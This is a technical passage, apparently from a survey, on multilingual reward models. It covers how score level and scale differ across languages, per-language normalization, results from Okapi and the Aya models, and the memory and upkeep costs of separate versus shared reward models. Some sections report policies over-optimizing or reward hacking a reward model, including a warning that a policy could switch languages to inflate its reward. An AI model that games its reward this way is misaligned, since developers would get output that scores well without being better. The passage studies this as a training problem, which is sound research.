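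Something other than the preference data must therefore set the level. If the last layer of a reward model adds a constant to every score, the gradient of the loss with respect to that constant is zero, so training on preference pairs leaves it at its initial value. A shared model gives an answer and its translation similar scores if the base model represents them similarly. This makes a common level more likely than with separate models, but the loss does not require it.

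*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability. A developer who wants to use scores to block unsafe answers needs an extra calibration step to convert them into probabilities.

### Differences in scale

The size of score differences is less arbitrary, because multiplying all scores by a constant changes the loss. A difference of 1 implies that a judge would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 implies 95%. A reward model should therefore learn larger differences in a language whose annotators agree more often, or in which it can more easily tell good answers from bad ones.

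Separately trained models can also differ in scale for less meaningful reasons. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the score differences, so the scale depends partly on when training stops. A model trained on 2,000 pairs and one trained on 80,000 may well end up with different scales even if their annotators were equally consistent.

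Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt in each of two languages. The scores are 2 and 1 in the first language, and 6 and 3 in the second. RLOO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt, gives advantages of +1 and −1 in the first language and +3 and −3 in the second. This removes the difference in level but not the difference in scale, so, all else equal, the second language changes a shared policy three times as much per prompt.

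The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model does not correct this. Under it, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. With $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 2.7 in the first language and 20 in the second. Using a single $\beta$ for all languages therefore restrains the policy less in the second language and makes over-optimization more likely there.

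The developer could instead subtract one average for all prompts. The mean of the four scores is 3, so the advantages would be −1 and −2 in the first language and +3 and 0 in the second. Training would then make both answers in the first language less likely, including the good one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method similar to RLOO, usually subtracts the mean score for the prompt and then divides by the standard deviation. This gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both languages. But two answers scored 2.01 and 2.00 would get the same advantages, so a trivial difference can produce a full-sized update.

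| Use of the scores | Effect of a different level | Effect of a different scale |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or choosing a DPO pair, for one prompt | None | None |
| RLOO, with all answers to a prompt in one language | None | Larger updates in some languages |
| GRPO, with all answers to a prompt in one language | None | None |
| One baseline for all prompts | Distorts training | Distorts training |
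| One quality threshold for all languages | Unequal acceptance | Unequal acceptance |
| Comparing answers in different languages | Favours some languages | Can change the ranking |

Most of the experiments in earlier sections compared responses to the same prompt, through pairwise accuracy, best-of-n or DPO pairs, so they would not have detected differences between languages in the level or scale of scores.

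### Higher scores for the same bad answers

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured these differences with four reward models and four language-model judges. They used the prompts and worse answers from RewardBench and M-RewardBench, which contain the same material in 23 languages. They left out the better answers because many score near the top of the scale, which would hide differences between languages.

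The four judges rated answers from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the same answers 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models have different scales, so the researchers standardized each model's scores before averaging them. Greek had the highest average, at 0.54, and English the lowest, at −0.54.

The reward models' scores tended to be higher in languages that make up a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (a rank correlation of −0.81). There were exceptions, such as Indonesian, which the researchers class as mid-resource but which had the same low average score as Chinese.

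Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for each reward model and task, at the median score, and counted how many answers passed in each language. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33.4 percentage points. The gap was 43.0 points for harder chat, 36.9 for safety and 20.1 for reasoning.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly. But 67% of the worse answers passed the threshold in Ukrainian, compared with 23% in English. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would miss almost all of this difference.

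The experiment does not compare separate reward models with a shared one. Only one of the eight evaluators, the judge M-Prometheus, was built for evaluation in many languages, and its scores varied across languages at least as much as those of the others. Its scores over the four tasks averaged 3.18 for Hindi and 2.50 for Italian, the widest range of any of the four judges. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that multilingual training alone does not keep scores at the same level across languages.

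Translation may account for part of the shift. M-RewardBench was translated by machine and then checked by people, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as professionally translated by people. A poor translation could make a harmful answer less clearly harmful and so raise its score.

### Does uncertainty raise scores?

The Bradley-Terry loss allows average scores to differ between languages, but it does not explain why several reward models would give higher scores to the same languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's scoring is more lenient in languages it has learned less well. They measured the model's uncertainty as the negative log-probability that the base model assigns to the whole answer, which is larger when the text is less predictable. Languages with higher uncertainty had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across all the reward models together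 and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models.

This measure adds up the values for all the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The average per token hardly differed between languages, because models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried measures that do not use token probabilities, such as disagreement among one reward model's five quality ratings. These also rose with the scores.

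Uncertainty is at most part of the explanation. Within the same language, three of the four reward models tended to give less predictable answers lower scores in both chat categories, the opposite of what would happen if uncertainty raised scores directly. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, an answer's language still helped predict its score after the researchers accounted for uncertainty.

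*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for good and bad answers to a request for a reading-comprehension exercise in 122 languages. The good answers were existing exercises, and the bad ones mixed passages, questions and choices from different exercises. In lower-resource languages, bad answers tended to score higher than in high-resource ones, while good answers scored lower. The pattern appeared in GPT-4, Prometheus 2 and the Skywork reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested.

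Son and colleagues divided each language's average score gap between good and bad answers by the largest such gap in any language, then averaged the results. A value of 1 means the gap is the same in every language. The commercial judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models barely exceeded 0.6. The measure compares only the size of the gaps, so it would not detect a constant added to every score in one language.

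The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues scored only bad answers. The apparently higher level of scores in Hindi may partly reflect a narrower range, since a model that cannot tell whether a Hindi answer is good would probably score good and bad answers more alike. Their figures give some support for this. After removing differences in level, they found that scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

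The distinction matters for any correction. Suppose a good and a bad answer score 5 and 1 in English, and 4 and 2 in another language. A developer who looked only at bad answers would subtract 1 from both scores in the second language, giving 3 and 1. The bad answers would then match, but the good answer would be 2 points below its English equivalent instead of 1.

### Rewards for answers in several languages

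In ordinary RLOO or GRPO training, all the answers to a prompt are usually in the same language, so a difference in score level between languages cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the policy answers one prompt in several languages, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could then learn to raise its reward by switching languages.

*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deliberately generates answers to each training question in several languages, because a model may answer correctly in French but incorrectly in Japanese. It then trains the policy on these answers with GRPO. An answer gets a reward only if it is in the assigned language, so the policy cannot switch to a language that happens to score well.

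The reward is not a trained reward model's score. It measures how similar an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. But the similarity scores have the same problem, because translations of the same text score higher for some pairs of languages than for others. Guo and colleagues correct the similarity $s$ between a reference $z$ in language $i$ and an answer $y$ in language $j$ as follows:

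$$r(y) = s(y,z) - \lambda(\mu_{ij} - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

Here, $\mu_{ij}$ is the average similarity between reference answers in language $i$ and their translations into language $j$, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over all language pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers estimated each $\mu_{ij}$ before training from 30 translated answers. In one example, a Korean answer scored 0.937 for similarity to the reference, and a more accurate Chinese answer scored 0.934. The correction changed these scores to 0.905 and 0.926, so the Chinese answer ranked first.

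A second version replaces each similarity with its rank in a distribution of scores for both matching and mismatched answers in that language pair. This can correct differences in spread as well as level.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score over five benchmarks was 32.15 with the first correction, 31.92 with the second, and 30.42 with ordinary GRPO in one language. With two other base models, the first correction improved results by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Guo and colleagues did not report results for multilingual answers with uncorrected rewards, so it is unclear how much the calibration contributed. They suggest that the method could work with other reward models, but they did not test any.

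### Normalizing scores within each language

A developer can apply a similar correction to separate reward models or a shared one. The simplest form uses the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of the scores in language $\ell$:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

The developer computes $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ for each language, using scores from either that language's own model or the shared model. The correction never changes the ranking of two answers in the same language, so pairwise accuracy cannot show whether it helped. In RLOO, subtracting $\mu_\ell$ has no effect, and only the division by $\sigma_\ell$ matters. Here $\sigma_\ell$ should measure how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt, because differences in average score between prompts cancel.

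Zhou and colleagues tested only the subtraction, which reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. They also report that it removed all the differences between the languages' average scores, as subtracting each language's mean always does. Part of the remaining gap came from differences in the spread of scores, and part came from particular answers that scored unusually high or low in one language, which no per-language correction can fix.

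The correction also requires knowing which language a text is in. Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting Hindi content inside an English frame. A standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Each language's threshold was set to accept half of the answers in that language, but the English threshold accepted 75% of the mixed texts.

More seriously, normalization can erase real differences in quality. Suppose scores are already comparable, and a policy's answers average 4 in English and 1 in Swahili because the Swahili answers are worse. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both languages, a threshold of 3 accepts 84% of the English answers and 2% of the Swahili ones. If each language's scores are then normalized using the policy's own answers in that language, the threshold that accepts 84% of the English answers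 also accepts 84% of the Swahili ones. Swahili users would then receive many answers that the developer would have rejected in English.

To avoid this, the developer needs to estimate $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ on answers of equal quality in every language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) does this for metrics that score machine translations. The researchers took good translations from English into nine languages, used GPT-4o to insert up to five serious errors into each, and had native speakers check the errors. Translations with the same number of errors got different scores in different languages. Normalizing the scores of COMET, a widely used metric, with means and standard deviations from this data raised their rank correlation with the intended quality of whole translation systems from 0.89 to 0.93. For individual translations, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.48.

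The gains are modest, and the study did not cover reward models. A similar dataset for reward models would be harder to build, because a mistranslated word is an error in any language, while an overly familiar tone may be a fault only in some.

### Training on comparisons between languages

The level of the scores is undetermined because both answers in every training pair respond to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't require this, and that comparing answers to different prompts can make the labels more reliable. If a pair compares a Spanish answer to a Spanish prompt with an English answer to an English prompt, the constants added to the two languages' scores cancel only if they are equal. Enough pairs of this kind would give a shared reward model a common level across languages. With separate models,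 the developer could get a common level by using these pairs to fit an offset for each language after training.

Someone would have to label these pairs, and language-model judges may be biased towards one language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that for non-English questions, some judges almost always preferred the English answer and others almost always preferred the answer in the question's language. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found less bias when four judges compared English answers with their Chinese translations. The judges called most pairs ties, and when they chose, they more often favoured Chinese.

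Translations could also supply the labels without a judge. If an answer and its translation are equally good, a developer can train the reward model to give them equal scores. This would work best where translation is reliable, but it is often unreliable for the low-resource languages where the method is most needed. It would also train the model to give an answer the same score in every language, even where readers of different languages would judge it differently.

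## Okapi and Aya: what happened when the policies were trained

Few projects have used preference training to produce finished policies in more than 20 languages. Okapi, from the University of Oregon and Adobe Research, trained a separate reward model and policy for each of 26 languages. Researchers at Cohere, the AI company that develops the Aya models, used one reward model and trained one policy for all 23 of their languages. Both projects improved their policies on average, though Cohere's started from a much stronger model. Neither project tried the other's design, so the results cannot show which kind of reward model is better. The Cohere study does show how the mix of languages in a policy's training data affects the result when the reward model stays the same.

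### Okapi: a reward model for each language

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, wanted to bring RLHF to openly available models in languages other than English. They took 52,000 English instructions with answers from a dataset called Alpaca and generated another 106,000 by a similar method. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000 into 26 languages, ranging from Russian and German to low-resource languages such as Nepali and Kannada. For each language, the researchers went through the same three steps:

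1. They fine-tuned a base model on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 42,000 of the other instructions, and ChatGPT ranked them. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings with the usual pairwise loss, starting from the fine-tuned model.
3. They trained the fine-tuned model with PPO on the remaining 64,000 instructions, using that language's reward model. This step changed only the top four layers of the network.

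Each language therefore had its own reward model, and the project's code, published as *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*, also trains them one language at a time. The published data contains four ranked answers for each of the 42,000 instructions. Lin and colleagues, who reused the data, count 42,000 preference comparisons per language, but four ranked answers can form six pairs, so each language could have up to 252,000.

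Unlike translate-train, Okapi translated only the instructions and produced new answers and rankings for each language. To rank the answers, ChatGPT first translated them and the instruction into English, then compared the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Lai and colleagues chose this procedure because ChatGPT worked better in English. It is a poor way to judge naturalness, since ChatGPT could make a Kannada sentence more or less fluent by translating it, and the Kannada reward model would then learn from the wrong ranking.

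Lai and colleagues tested the policies on ChatGPT's translations of three multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests common sense, and MMLU covers academic and professional knowledge. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The BLOOM averages cover all 26 languages, and the LLaMA averages cover the 14 that LLaMA supports. Both base models have about 7 billion parameters.

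| Base model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM | HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM | MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA | ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA | HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA | MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

The models trained only with supervised fine-tuning used all 158,000 examples, so the last two columns compare two ways of using the same instructions. Preference training gave small but consistent gains of 0.3 to 2.5 points. On ARC and HellaSwag, the BLOOM policies with preference training beat the ones without it in all 26 languages.

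The gains were smaller in low-resource languages. With BLOOM, preference training added 1.7 points on ARC in high-resource languages and 0.9 in low-resource ones. On HellaSwag, it added 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. After preference training, the low-resource policies scored 25.6% on ARC and 26.1% on MMLU. Guessing gives about 25% on these four-option questions, so the scores can hardly show whether a reward model helped.

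Multiple-choice accuracy is also an odd measure of RLHF, which trains a policy to write better answers. A policy could have become much more helpful in Hindi without answering more science questions correctly. Lai and colleagues did not have people or a language model compare the policies' written answers, and they did not report the reward models' accuracy.

Okapi also had no shared reward model to compare with its separate ones. A researcher could train one on Okapi's ranked answers from all 26 languages and repeat the PPO step with everything else unchanged, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

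### Why later models without preference training did better

Dang and colleagues report that two later multilingual models outperformed Okapi without any preference training. One, introduced in *Aya Model* (2024), was fine-tuned to follow instructions in 101 languages. The other, Aya 23, covers 23 languages. If separate reward models had produced good policies, one might expect those policies to beat models that had no preference training.

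Dang and colleagues suspect that Okapi was weak because its data relied heavily on translation and was therefore of low quality. Translated text often has unnatural features, known as translationese, and a policy trained on it can learn to reproduce them. This explanation is plausible, but most of the gap probably existed before anyone trained a reward model.

Dang and colleagues tested Aya 23 8B on Okapi's translation of MMLU, so its scores can be roughly compared with Okapi's. In the eight non-English languages with results for both Aya and LLaMA, LLaMA averaged 30.0% before any fine-tuning, and Okapi's preference-trained versions averaged 31.0%. Aya 23 8B averaged 49.6% without preference training. The testing procedures may have differed somewhat, but the gap of nearly 19 points is far larger than the one point LLaMA gained from Okapi's entire training process. MMLU mainly tests knowledge,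 which a model gets mostly from pretraining, so even a perfect reward model could hardly have closed that gap.

Okapi trained a separate policy for each language, with its own supervised fine-tuning, reward model and PPO run, so no stage could benefit from fine-tuning data in other languages. If this separation hurt performance, any of these stages could have been responsible. Okapi also differed from the Aya models in its base models, instruction data and ranking method. Its low scores are therefore not evidence that a shared reward model would have worked better.

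Other researchers have since used the rankings. Lin and colleagues took 16,000 samples per language from Okapi's data to find shared initial parameters for their reward models.

### Cohere's reward model for 23 languages

Dang and colleagues began with Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained on 23 languages and fine-tuned to follow instructions, but had given no preference training. They could therefore attribute any later improvement to their own preference training.

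They used a Cohere reward model from May 2024 that scored 88.2 on RewardBench, fourth place at the time. They do not say which languages its preference data covered, so it could be a shared reward model or one trained mostly on English. In either case, a single reward model scored the answers in all 23 languages.

On 512 randomly selected examples per language, the reward model made the same choice as GPT-4 Turbo in 87.9% of cases in English, 91.0% in Portuguese, 88.7% in Vietnamese, 85.5% in German and 84.4% in Turkish. The average over all 23 languages was 87.3%. With this sample size, each language's figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so there is little sign that the reward model did worse outside English.

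The test may have been easy, though. The answers came from two Cohere models, Command and Command R+, which also supplied the preference pairs for training. Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, Command R+ wrote an answer in the target language, and Command wrote one in English, which the researchers then translated. They wanted the policy to learn to avoid translationese. The reward model ranked the translated answer worse in 91% of cases.

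If the agreement test also used translated Command answers, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could have agreed most of the time only because both ranked translations lower. The test would then provide less evidence that the reward model can choose between two fluent Turkish answers, which it has to do in RLOO because the policy writes both answers directly in Turkish.

### Four mixtures of training languages

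Dang and colleagues trained the policy on four sets of prompts, using each set once with DPO and once with RLOO. The first set had 50,000 English prompts. The second also had 50,000, split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The other two were the 23-language mixtures described earlier, with about 2,200 and 10,000 prompts per language.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's answers with those of the original Aya 23 8B on 200 prompts per language. The judge could call a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The table shows win rates in percent, with the win rate minus the loss rate in brackets.

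| Training prompts | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 (+2.7) | 46.4 (+7.5) | 52.0 (+18.5) | 47.5 (+9.0) |
| 50,000 in five languages | 43.8 (+4.7) | 54.4 (+18.6) | 50.5 (+22.0) | 55.5 (+25.0) |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0 (+9.9) | 54.0 (+16.0) | 44.5 (+8.0) | 53.0 (+16.0) |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2 (+11.2) | 53.4 (+16.4) | 57.5 (+26.5) | 53.0 (+18.0) |

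All eight policies beat the original model on average, including the two trained only on English. RLOO had a higher average win rate than DPO with every training mixture. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, RLOO also beat DPO on average with every mixture, by 4.0 to 12.6 points. The exception was English after English-only training, where DPO won 46.5% of comparisons and RLOO won 37.5%.

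Adding languages helped, but how many were needed depended on the training method. DPO kept improving as the mixture grew from five languages to 23. With RLOO, nearly all of the benefit came from the first few additional languages, and the win rate was about the same with five languages (54.4%) as with 23 (54.0%).

RLOO's result with five languages is more surprising in the languages that were absent from the policy's preference training. The next table covers only those languages.

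| Training prompts | Languages left out | DPO win rate | RLOO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 22 | 42.9 | 46.3 |
| 50,000 in five languages | 18 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

The five-language RLOO policy did at least as well in the 18 other languages as it did overall. The two averages imply that its win rate in the five training languages was about 53%. All five use the Latin alphabet, while the other 18 include Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Korean and Chinese. Dang and colleagues do not give the policy's results for each language, so some of the 18 may have gained much less than others.

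During the five-language run, the reward model never scored an answer in Arabic or Korean. The policy improved in languages outside the five only because the training in those five carried over. A developer with a multilingual policy might therefore need a reward model that is reliable in only a handful of languages, which would make separate reward models for the remaining languages less useful.

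Aya 23's pretraining and instruction tuning had already covered all 23 languages, so the same transfer is unlikely in a language that the policy's training barely covered. The test prompts also came from a set whose creators had avoided questions about particular cultures or places. Good answers to such questions are the most likely to differ between languages, so the test could not show whether preferences learned in German suit Arabic speakers.

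The pattern was different for summaries, where RLOO did better with 23 training languages than with five. Dang and colleagues tested the policies on news articles in 15 of the languages. RLOO's win rate was 58.0% after English-only training, 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23, all on 50,000 prompts. DPO improved less, with win rates between 50.5% and 56.7%. Its best policy also wrote much longer summaries than the original model (234 tokens on average, compared with 138), which may have influenced the judge. The best RLOO policy averaged 171 tokens, and Dang and colleagues consider length an unlikely reason for its large gain.

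### Did the other languages interfere with English?

Spreading a fixed total of 50,000 prompts across 23 languages, instead of using English alone, left only about 2,200 in English. The English win rate still rose from 47.5% to 53.0% under RLOO, but it fell from 52.0% to 44.5% under DPO. Dang and colleagues conclude that English can benefit from training in other languages, and that DPO is more prone to negative interference.

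Both changes could be due to chance. The English test had 200 prompts, so the rise under RLOO was 11 prompts and the fall under DPO was 15. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The other RLOO mixtures also outperformed English-only training in English, which makes the gain more credible, but the loss under DPO appeared in only one run.

A shortage of English data may also explain the loss, and more simply than interference does. English made up about 4% of both 23-language mixtures, but the smaller one had only 2,200 English pairs, while the larger had 10,000. That was apparently enough, since the larger mixture gave DPO its best English win rate, 57.5%. If the other 22 languages had been interfering with English, they should have done so in the larger mixture too.

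The way Dang and colleagues built the preference pairs could have made this worse. Outside English, the losing answer was usually a translation, so DPO could lower its loss by learning to avoid translationese. Learning this would help little in English, where neither answer was a translation. RLOO does not have this problem because it learns from the policy's own answers instead of those pairs, and what makes one German answer score higher than another may well apply in English too. This would explain why English gained under RLOO and lost under DPO, but Dang and colleagues did not test the explanation by training DPO on pairs without translated answers.

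### The largest RLOO run got worse

Increasing the 23-language data from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts raised DPO's average win rate from 47.0% to 50.2% but did not help RLOO. In seven of the eight runs, the policy performed best at the end of training, after two passes through the data. In the eighth, RLOO with 230,000 prompts, performance fell sharply after half a pass. The table shows results for the best version from that run, before the decline.

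Dang and colleagues suggest that the policy may have over-optimized the reward model. A reward model is probably easier to exploit in some languages than in others, and this run used more prompts in more languages, which gave the policy more chances to find weaknesses. The DPO run on the same prompts did not get worse, which fits this explanation because DPO does not let the policy search for new high-scoring answers.

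The number of languages may have had little to do with the decline. The largest run began to get worse after half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs stopped at 100,000, after two passes through 50,000. An RLOO run on English alone might also have got worse if it had continued for longer. Training on 230,000 prompts in five languages, or measuring the win rate in each language as the decline began, could have shown whether the number of languages or the length of training was responsible.

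If the reward model caused the problem, separate reward models might not have prevented it. A policy can over-optimize any reward model, and a reward model trained on little data in a single language may be easier to exploit. Differences in the scale of scores between languages could also have contributed, because they affect the size of RLOO's updates, but Dang and colleagues did not report the scores by language.

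Before the decline, the largest RLOO run had improved the policy in every language, with wins exceeding losses by 7 percentage points in French at the low end and 36 in Hindi at the high end. The DPO policy trained on the same prompts improved in 22 of the 23 languages and got worse in Spanish, where it won 39.5% of comparisons and lost 50.0%. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between win and loss rates is about 13 points, so the Spanish loss could be due to chance. These results show no sign that the single reward model failed in any language.

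Averaged over the 23 languages, the policy also beat three other models that were current in 2024, with win rates of 69.5% against Gemma 1.1 7B, 72.4% against Llama 3 8B and 77.5% against Mistral 7B v0.3. The original Aya 23 8B had already beaten them, with win rates between 62.1% and 69.0%. In English, however, the trained policy lost to Llama 3 by 59.0% to 37.5% and to Mistral by 57.5% to 36.5%. Preference training barely changed its scores on general knowledge, but its average on school mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points.

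None of the eight runs used separate reward models. The study shows that training with one reward model can improve a policy's answers in 23 languages at once. To find out whether separate models would do better, a researcher would have to train both kinds on the same preference data and use each in an otherwise identical RLOO run.

### Aya Expanse: separate policies, one source of rewards

Cohere's next multilingual models made more use of the reward model and trained some of the policies separately. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Expanse*, describe two models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which cover the same 23 languages. An internal Cohere reward model scored answers at three stages:

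- **Choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning.** The researchers trained a pool of models for different groups of languages. Every model in the pool answered each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest score.
- **Offline DPO.** They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from the first stage and trained the policy on these pairs.
- **Online DPO.** The policy wrote several new answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy on the resulting pairs. They repeated this three times.

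Dang, Singh and colleagues found that offline training followed by online training worked better than either alone. Going beyond three rounds of online DPO brought little benefit and sometimes led to reward hacking. Similar over-optimization may have damaged the largest RLOO run.

All three stages compared answers to the same prompt, so differences in score level between languages did not matter. But any mistake the reward model made repeatedly would affect the policy at every stage. If it overrated long Persian answers, for example, it would select them as examples for the policy to imitate, then rank them higher in both rounds of DPO.

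The language-specific part of Aya Expanse was in the policies. At several points the researchers trained separate models for different language families and merged them into one by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of parameters of model $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, equal weights give 0.3. The researchers merged models after the first stage and again in each round of preference training. Each group's data also included English, Spanish and French, which made the merging more reliable.

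Dang, Singh and colleagues grouped the languages by family as a compromise, because merging works best when the models differ from one another but each is good on its own. They say that training one model per language and merging them all does not bring the same benefits, because the models miss out on transfer between related languages, but their description of the method gives no figures for this comparison. They do report that merging helped the 32-billion-parameter model up to three times as much as the smaller one.

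Supervised training on the selected answers improved the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B by more than 9.1% compared with Aya 23, and preference training improved it by a further 7.1%. The reward model, better training data and merging all contributed to both gains. The researchers did not test the same process with a different reward model for each language family.

### Tiny Aya and its regional models

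Cohere took specialization further in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters, trained on 70 languages. One version is balanced across all the languages. Three others specialize in particular regions, together targeting languages from Africa, South Asia, Europe, Asia-Pacific and West Asia.

The specialization happened during post-training, which includes instruction tuning and preference training. Salamanca and colleagues call their approach "region-aware", but their summary does not mention reward models. A regional policy does not require a regional reward model, as Aya Expanse shows. The release is therefore evidence that Cohere considers regional policies worth offering, but not clear evidence of how best to train reward models.

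Even with this training, performance depends on how much data a language has. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested Tiny Aya alongside other models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that it was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data and did relatively poorly in low- and mid-resource ones. Many of the other models were larger, and the test included languages with very few speakers, such as Apurinã in Brazil, which may not have been among the 70 languages Tiny Aya was trained on.

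## Costs, and designs that share part of the model

Separate reward models multiply memory and upkeep by the number of languages, although training them takes about as much computation as training one shared model. Several designs reduce memory and upkeep by sharing most of the parameters and keeping a small separate part for each language. Researchers have built reward models this way, but usually to serve different users or to measure uncertainty. The main exception is the meta-learning study in which Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on several languages so that it could adapt quickly to a new one.

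### Memory for 23 languages

*CroCo* used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score answers in several languages. In the usual 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per parameter, the weights of one such model take up about 16 GB. A set of 23 models, one per language, would take up about 368 GB, and each further language would add about 16 GB. *mR3* covers 72 languages with a single model, while 72 separate models of 8 billion parameters would take up 1,152 GB.

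The two designs differ much less in the compute and memory needed for training. If a developer has 10,000 preference pairs in each of 23 languages and makes one pass through them, both designs process 230,000 pairs with a model of the same size. Peak memory is also similar, because the developer can train the separate models one after another. In either design, full fine-tuning with a standard optimizer needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, separate training requires choosing a learning rate and a stopping point 23 times, and a language with few pairs has little data to spare for that.

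### When all the models must be in memory

To label pairs for DPO, a developer can load the Spanish reward model, score all the Spanish answers, unload it and move on to the next language, so the reward model never needs more than 16 GB. The same is true when each language has its own policy, as in Okapi, because each training run uses only one reward model.

Training one policy online on every language is much more demanding. A typical batch contains prompts in many languages, and RLOO needs a score for every answer before it can update the policy. The weights of the 23 reward models alone would fill most of five 80 GB GPUs, on top of the memory for the policy and its frozen reference copy. Each reward model would score only about one answer in 23 and otherwise sit idle.

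The developer could instead keep the reward models in ordinary computer memory and copy them to a graphics processor one at a time. Scoring one mixed batch could then require copying all 368 GB. At 20 GB per second, this takes about 18 seconds, or about five hours over 1,000 updates. Limiting each update to one language would avoid most of the copying, but the policy might then swing back and forth between languages. Best-of-n sampling for live users has a similar problem because requests can arrive in any language.

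### Data, testing and upkeep

Preference data may cost more than memory. Separate reward models need enough preference pairs in every language, and Okapi used ranked answers to 42,000 instructions in each of its 26 languages. A shared model can combine a large English dataset with small ones in other languages, and a single-source model needs only one dataset. Machine translation is cheaper than new human judgements, but each pair has a prompt and two answers, so translating 10,000 English pairs into 22 languages requires 660,000 translations. The translation cost is the same for separate models and a shared one.

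Every design needs testing in every language. If a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, a test with 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Testing 23 languages this way takes 11,500 pairs. Some should come from native speakers, because translated tests can be misleading. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses three benchmarks, partly to cover both translated and native-speaker data.

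The designs differ more in what the developer has to retrain and retest after a change.

| Change | Separate reward models | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Train and test one model | Train further, then test every language |
| Wrong labels in one language | Retrain and test one model | Retrain, then test every language |
| Wrong labels in English pairs translated into every language | Retrain and test all 23 models | Retrain one model, then test every language |
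| New base model | Retrain and test all 23 models | Retrain one model, then test every language |

A developer can add Thai to a shared reward model by continuing to train it on Thai pairs alone, but this may lower accuracy in the other languages. Mixing in some of the old data is safer. If each language has its own model, adding a Thai model doesn't change the Korean one. But separate models can still share faults. If the original English judgements favoured long answers, 22 models trained on translations will probably favour long answers too.

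Separate models also need a way to detect the language of each text. This is easy for most prompts but harder for mixed text, such as the Hindi content in an English frame that Zhou and colleagues tested. Adapters and per-language output heads need language detection too.

### Adapters on a common base

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes what a model does without requiring a full new copy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) describes the usual form. Each original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

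$$z_{\text{out}} = W_0 z_{\text{in}} + BA\,z_{\text{in}}$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, where $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapted model initially gives the same output as the original.

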